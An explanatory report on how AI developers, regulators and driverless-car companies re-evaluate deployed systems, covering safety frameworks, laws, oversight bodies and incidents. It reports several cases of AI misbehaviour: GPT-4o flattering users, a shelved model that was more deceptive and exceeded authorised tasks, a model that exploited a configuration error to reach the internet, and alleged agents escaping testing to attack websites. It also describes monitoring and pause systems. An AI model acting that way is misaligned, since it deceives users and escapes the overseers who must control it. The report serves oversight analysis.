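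Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive tests every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months of accumulated model improvements, with an earlier test if effective computing power quadrupled. It had found that on the three-month schedule, teams were repeating tests when they could have been improving them.

OpenAI's framework relies more on changes to the system. It covers new models that advance the frontier, and existing models when a change in how people can use them makes the earlier assessment inapplicable, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). OpenAI also sets a regular schedule in a separate framework written to comply with the law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its model reports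 at least every six months and assesses the separate framework every year.

Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. Its framework provides for updating the case after release as testers find new attacks or the company revises its view of the threats. These updates would cover the new attack that Anthropic's special triggers leave out, if someone at Google DeepMind recognises its importance.

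The frameworks change often too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint directors to the board. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its own framework after the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results.

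Anthropic's policy has no explicit rule for withdrawing a released model. The company must explain in each Risk Report why it is right to continue, but no particular test result obliges it to stop.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's policy used to come closer to such a rule. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this language.

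It also removed the tiered "AI Safety Levels", which had set out safeguards for models more capable than current ones. It made protection against the theft of a model by a foreign state a recommendation for the whole industry. It dropped a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior researcher, along with Anthropic's promise to make a formal case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. References to radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks were also removed. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

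Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. The first is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Another is that some safeguards may be impossible for a single company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

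The other main reason is that capability thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, which was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments are unlikely to act on this kind of evidence.

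The junior-researcher threshold had also become ambiguous. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model had not crossed it, but that confirming this was becoming difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later, though it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage in the meantime. Dropping a threshold just as it becomes hard to stay below invites the suspicion that the company accepted it only while it required nothing of them.

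Williams and Freund at first worried mainly about the loss of the pause commitment. A company would have faced public scrutiny for breaking such a promise and sent governments a credible warning by keeping it. They later viewed the change more favorably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. An escape clause in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. The old thresholds also gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily come to think the policy was more binding than it was.

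The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If three companies are within a month of each other and one is careless, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the revision. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders can't predict whether it would.

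OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much 12 companies had promised in their safety frameworks. The researchers, from SaferAI, turned risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each framework on every criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

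Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which means that a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the difficulty of the problem. The gap between the median and the best combination of existing practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, which is the most worrying result for re-evaluation. If a company tests only for weapons and cyberattack risks, its framework may have no procedure for a danger that users discover after release. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. If a company promises only to avoid "severe" harm without defining "severe", new evidence from a deployed model can't show that the company has exceeded its limit.

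The scores apply to written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. Siméon Campos co-wrote both the scoring study and the paper that supplied its benchmark, so the group was partly applying its own idea of a good framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study appeared two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the top score is for a version that no longer applies.

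### What binds the developers

The companies wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, but European and American lawmakers have since made some of the contents compulsory. The main review and reporting duties are as follows.

| Rules | Legal force | Regular review | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Framework every 12 months; reports on the most capable models every 6 months, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
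| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Framework every year | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Framework every year | 72 hours |

The EU code, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, has the most complete set of triggers for updating a risk report. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples include giving the model new tools, a material change in how customers use it, a serious incident or near miss, and new research that casts doubt on the original tests. If the signatory is making the change, it must update the report before releasing the change. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems give the provider of a hiring tool no comparable list.

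SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could discourage specific promises, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate."

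It is also somewhat unclear which promises the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI each address legal requirements in a compliance framework separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the better-known Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach and may go beyond the law. Before fining a company for breaking a promise in its voluntary policy, a regulator may therefore have to show that the promise is legally part of the company's compliance framework.

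California's first major case against a frontier developer relies on more general law. In November 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI for alleged unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

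The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement, the White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors up to a month before those standards are settled.

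### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented withdrawal of a model involved a fault that none of the capability thresholds covered. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

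The update's scores on standard evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It relied on the evaluation scores and A/B results and released the update.

An A/B test is a poor way to detect sycophancy. If 55% of users prefer a reply that praises their business plan to one that points out its flaws, the flattering model will score better, and a larger test will only make that result look more certain. The training had a similar weakness, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the signals that previously kept sycophancy in check.

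Users soon posted examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it runs the model on its own computers and still had the old version. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

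Afterwards, OpenAI changed its release rules so that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the measurements look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers who simply talk to the model, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let some users try updates early. The first change matters most for human oversight because the testers had noticed the problem before release but had no formal power to override favourable average results.

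### Two models held back in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

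In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

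The difference between the two risks helps explain why one model had a limited release and the other had none. The danger from Mythos Preview depended largely on who used it. A bank's security team and a criminal gang could use the same ability for opposite purposes, so Anthropic could reduce the risk by choosing the users. Choosing users helps much less if the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, because even careful users may be deceived.

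Neither decision followed from a capability threshold. Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its policy two months before it restricted Mythos Preview, and the old policy had listed them only as a subject under assessment. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behaviour. Both companies were thus more cautious than their thresholds required. This is reassuring about their judgement in these two cases, but the thresholds would have been a poor guide to their decisions. Companies that can be stricter than their written policies can usually also revise them.

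### Who inside a company can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the trust. If a major argument for going ahead is that competitors' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This rule sensibly involves more people in the decision when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

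OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. Company leadership decides whether to follow them, and a board committee oversees the process. Among the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, and the median score for having one was 0%.

The old US guidance for banks required critics who gained nothing from a model's approval and had the standing to stop its use. A chief executive preparing to release a model gains from its approval, and an advisory group may lack the standing to stop it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by giving at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

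People also need to be able to stop a model that is still in training. Under the system OpenAI described in August, monitoring software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A model could therefore keep running for an hour after the activity is detected. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered.

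After a model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. By November it had automated part of the decision to pause. If a research model reaches the internet, an automated system now pauses the work and alerts security staff, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). When someone orders a halt, the system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds, and people still decide when to resume.

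### What outside reviewers can check

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company may withhold material from them only for legal reasons. Anthropic sends them the report up to a week after the board receives it, and they have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the company has made its decision.

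On 20 October 2026, METR, the non-profit that compared the frameworks, published a review of one part of an Anthropic Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

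If a model is safe because of good safeguards, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too, but an argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability no longer holds once a new model gains that ability. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

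OpenAI began a broader experiment in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover secure on-site work, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company can examine its monitoring systems directly instead of relying on a report. But there are few qualified reviewers, as METR's work for both companies shows, and those who need continued access may hesitate to offend their hosts.

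### Amodei's proposals

Williams and Freund had pointed out that if Anthropic's real difficulty is collective action, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The laws would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

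Such laws would apply to the careless competitors that Anthropic's own commitments don't cover, since every developer would have to stop at the same point. The waiting period would also let outside reviewers who need 30 days finish before the developer relied on the new model, and would give the developer at least another month to act on their findings.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. Resident evaluators and a three-month wait would burden a new competitor more than Anthropic, so the concern deserves an answer. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, as SB 53 does with its heaviest duties. Amodei's personal interest in the outcome is a good reason to have someone else draft the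 details, but it doesn't weaken the argument about careless competitors.

A delay may also achieve little by itself. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A mandatory wait for all developers could have a larger effect, but much of its value would depend on whether evaluators used the time to find problems and whether anyone had the power to act on them.

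## Driverless cars

A company testing driverless cars can put a trained person in the driver's seat who can steer and brake. Uber did this in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road on the evening of 18 March 2018. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate car makers.

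| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, not in the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Begins to slow gradually and sounds an alert | |
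| 0.02 | | Takes the steering wheel |

The software changed the woman's label several times. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's lane. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators sometimes met people doing this.

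Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not merely make it less severe. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking, which could have interfered with Uber's radar. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, but the system alerted her only a fifth of a second before impact, rather than when the delay began.

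The operator of the Uber test car was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

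Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She could have prevented the death, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and did little to check that she was doing it.

### Why a person watching is a weak safeguard

Suppose a test car needs help once every 200 hours. An operator who spends 30 hours a week in the car will see nothing go wrong for almost seven weeks at a time, and she will learn from nearly all of that time that she can look away. If the developer makes the car ten times more reliable, she will go more than a year between problems. The research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Later experiments on overseers examine this result in more detail.

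A more reliable car can be safer overall even if its operator catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose a car has 100 dangerous failures per million miles and the operator misses 10% of them, leaving ten uncorrected. If the developer cuts the failures to ten but the operator now misses half, five go uncorrected. The tenfold drop in failures has only halved the number that go uncorrected. A company that assumed the operator would still catch 90% would expect one uncorrected failure per million miles instead of five.

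After the crash, Uber made it easier for operators to keep watching the road. It went back to two operators per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera system that sounds an alert if the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and left the factory-fitted emergency braking on. These measures are sensible for a test programme, but a taxi service would gain little from automating the driving if it still had to employ two people per car.

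### Remote assistance

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary and the largest American robotaxi company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat and nobody watching each car continuously from elsewhere. When the software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the car's video and answers.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) put the number of remote workers on duty at about 70 worldwide in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. The cars were providing over 400,000 rides a week, so even if the workers did nothing else, they would have had less than two minutes for each ride.

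The car's speed limits what a remote worker can do. A car travelling at 45 km/h covers 12.5 metres every second. If a remote worker needs five seconds to receive a question, understand the scene and reply, the car travels 62.5 metres before it can act on the answer. A car that brakes immediately at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's software allowed, stops in about 11 metres. In Tempe, if the car had called for help when its sensors first detected the woman, a reply five seconds later would have arrived 0.6 seconds before the impact, when the car needed about two seconds to stop.

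Remote assistance therefore works only if the car can keep itself safe while it waits, usually by slowing down or stopping, but stopping also carries risks. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road while their requests for confirmation piled up. If 300 cars request help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers need about two minutes to reach the last car. A company has to plan its staffing for such days as well as for average ones.

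On 3 February 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, sent 14 questions about these workers to each of seven companies. Waymo's chief safety officer then told a Senate hearing that some of its remote workers were in the Philippines, and Representative Carter, a Georgia Republican, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate (Carter, 2026). Waymo told Markey that about half of the workers on duty were in the United States (Hawkins, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, 2026). The workers give advice, and the car's software remains responsible for the driving. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

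Companies differ in what they let remote staff do. According to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), Tesla acknowledged that its remote staff occasionally drive its cars, and only Waymo used workers overseas. In its 31 March summary of the companies' replies, Senator Markey's office (2026) described a "patchwork of safety practices". The office's report argues that a car with no safety driver needs much stricter standards for remote staff than one with a person on board.

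The share of remote workers' answers that are wrong would be a better measure of safety than where the workers sit, which has been the focus of the debate. Their location affects the connection delay and their knowledge of local traffic rules. One wrong answer, from a worker in Michigan, became part of a federal investigation.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

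Waymo explained the fault in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. That change exposed a fault in the feature. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it drove on.

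Waymo's monitoring picked up what turned out to be the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent, and found the cause. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to issue a fix before the next regular release, and the company installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

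NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to investigate on 17 October. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, had documented 19 violations by early December. It asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the violations came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo had assured the district about its software updates.

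Some of those five cars may still have been running the old software, because Waymo needed 12 days to update the whole fleet. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions a violation on 1 December, which that delay can't explain. The next day, Waymo's safety board decided on a recall, which the company announced on 5 December. Waymo declined to suspend service around schools because it believed the fix was sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

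The recall covered 3,067 cars but changed none of them, since all had received the fix weeks earlier. Its value was legal, because Waymo had now told the regulator, NHTSA, what the defect was and how it had fixed it, and NHTSA could later check whether that was true.

The violations continued, and by late January the Austin district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB had also opened its own investigation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented case, from 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. Its software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, though nobody was hurt.

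The car had correctly stopped for the school bus, but a human worker's answer led it to pass. Delay was not the problem, because the car was standing still. Other drivers were passing the bus at the time, which may have made the scene confusing. A safer design might let a worker tell a moving car to stop for a bus, but keep a stopped car in place until its own sensors also registered that the bus's signals were off. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the investigators, who have not yet determined a probable cause.

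On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has further improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query was still open in early December.

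It is hard to judge how bad the cars' record is because the cameras count violations but not the times a car stopped correctly. Twenty violations would be a 1% failure rate in 2,000 encounters with buses, but 0.01% in 200,000. Austin has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a school year, and the vast majority involved human drivers, but there are also far more human drivers. Waymo could calculate its failure rate from its own data, and publishing it before and after each fix would be the clearest evidence that the fix had worked.

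### What Cruise left out

Waymo's regulators learned of the problem while it was happening, whereas regulators got an incomplete account of a crash involving Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. This took only a few seconds, too little time for a remote worker to step in.

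Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended with the first stop, and the department did not receive the full recording until 13 October. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road in the meantime. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

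A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the whole video but had trouble with their internet connection, and that nobody then mentioned the dragging. It found no plan to deceive the DMV. Even so, the officials who could suspend the cars did not know about the dragging for 11 days. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

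### The rules that force a re-evaluation

Federal regulators in the United States rely mainly on what happens after companies start using automated driving software on public roads, and do not approve it beforehand. Under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and relaxed in 2025, companies must report certain crashes, the more serious kinds within five days. When a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation.

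This order would never have revealed the school bus problem, because none of the cars had crashed. The rules on defect recalls are broader. A manufacturer must report and remedy any vehicle defect that creates an unreasonable risk, even if nobody has been hurt, and NHTSA treats software like any other part. These rules are also in force, but they apply only once somebody has recognised a pattern as a defect. Waymo took about ten weeks from the first known school bus case to do so, although it had begun to install a fix after six.

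California also requires a company to get one permit from the DMV to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy its cars commercially. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. It must have its deployment permit amended before driving in new areas or under new conditions, so the DMV reviews an expansion before anything has gone wrong. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately, as it did with Cruise. Since July 2026, state law has let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice on to the DMV. This would cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

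The United Nations' planned regulation on automated driving systems would go furthest. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, meaning standing procedures and named people for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. They would also have to present a safety case, monitor their vehicles in service, and report to the authorities. They would have to revise the safety case if data from the road contradicted it. Uber had no safety division or corporate safety plan in 2018, so it would have been very unlikely to pass such an audit.

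A UN working group approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after countries receive formal notice of them, so this one could not bind anybody before 2027. A UN regulation in force since 2021 already requires a safety management system and reporting for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. The United States has not joined the agreement behind these regulations, but the UN has prepared a parallel text under another agreement that the United States has joined.

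### Are the cars safer without a driver?

The most careful published comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared the crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 92% figure matches the company's later claim of twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

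Waymo has an interest in the result, but the differences are so large that moderate errors in the human estimates would not reverse them. The comparison is much weaker for deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. If a fleet drives *N* miles without a death, the upper end of a 95% confidence range for its death rate is about 3/*N*. To show a rate below the human one, it would need to drive 3 / (1.2 per 100 million) = 250 million miles without a death. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, this would take more than a year.

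During that year the company will release new software many times. The figures combine all the versions, and a fault like the one in the August 2025 release, which caused no crashes, would hardly change them. A good average therefore does not justify skipping the assessment of an update.

The evidence counts against requiring a person on board in the cities and conditions it covers. Waymo's cars achieved this record without one, and Uber's crash in Tempe shows how little an idle operator may add. Waymo's cars did have help from remote staff, so the record can't justify removing them, and it doesn't cover other companies. Most of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin still carried a safety driver in early 2026. A company at that stage has good reason to keep one, provided it checks that the driver is watching the road, which Uber did not do.

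## Automated decisions on benefits, credit and jobs

When software refuses someone a benefit, a loan or a job, the law may require a person to make the decision, even if the software is accurate. The usual justification is that the person refused is owed reasons, a hearing, and a correction if the decision was wrong. By contrast, a driverless car may not need a person on board if its crash record is good enough.

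Suppose a city decides 50,000 benefit claims a year. Its officials get 4% wrong and its software would get 2% wrong, so automation would cut mistakes from 2,000 to 1,000. The lower error rate doesn't help a claimant whose case is among the 1,000. The software may have refused her claim because it counted a loan from her sister as income. She needs to learn the reason, explain the loan to someone who can consider facts the form had no box for, and get the refusal reversed.

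The opposing view is that requiring a human decision makes things worse for most claimants. At 20 minutes each, 50,000 claims take almost 16,700 hours, about a year's work for ten full-time officials, and people may wait weeks for money they need for rent. Two officials can decide the same file differently. Officials can also be prejudiced, as later experiments on discrimination and oversight show, and their prejudice is harder to detect than a program's, because a tester can run a program on thousands of invented claims that differ only in the claimant's name. On this view, a clear explanation and a quick appeal are enough.

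A city could also let the software grant claims alone but require an official to decide before any refusal. If the software would grant 80% of claims, officials would have to examine only the remaining 10,000, which two people could do. Claimants would get a hearing when they most need it, since an appeal may come too late for someone who has already missed the rent. However, nobody would check for wrongly granted claims, which can turn into debts years later.

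### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone. As Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), it applies only if a decision about a person is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and fully automated recruitment as further examples.

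An organisation may automate such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

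Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. If it were only a right, a company could automate its refusals until someone objected, and few people would object if they didn't know software had refused them. The EU's Court of Justice has since treated it as a prohibition in principle, according to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* A company therefore needs an exception before it starts automating these decisions.

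In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, over automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts if it detected possible fraud or if customer ratings were too low, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the EU's joint body of privacy regulators.

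Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. A later review would not have replaced the income a driver lost while suspended. Uber has stopped the violations but appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The courts may therefore have to decide how much human review there was in practice.

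### When a score is itself the decision

Many companies score people but leave it to others to accept or refuse them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and gives banks the score. After a bank turned down a woman with a poor score, she asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA told her what it was and roughly how its method worked, but not how it weighted her data, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

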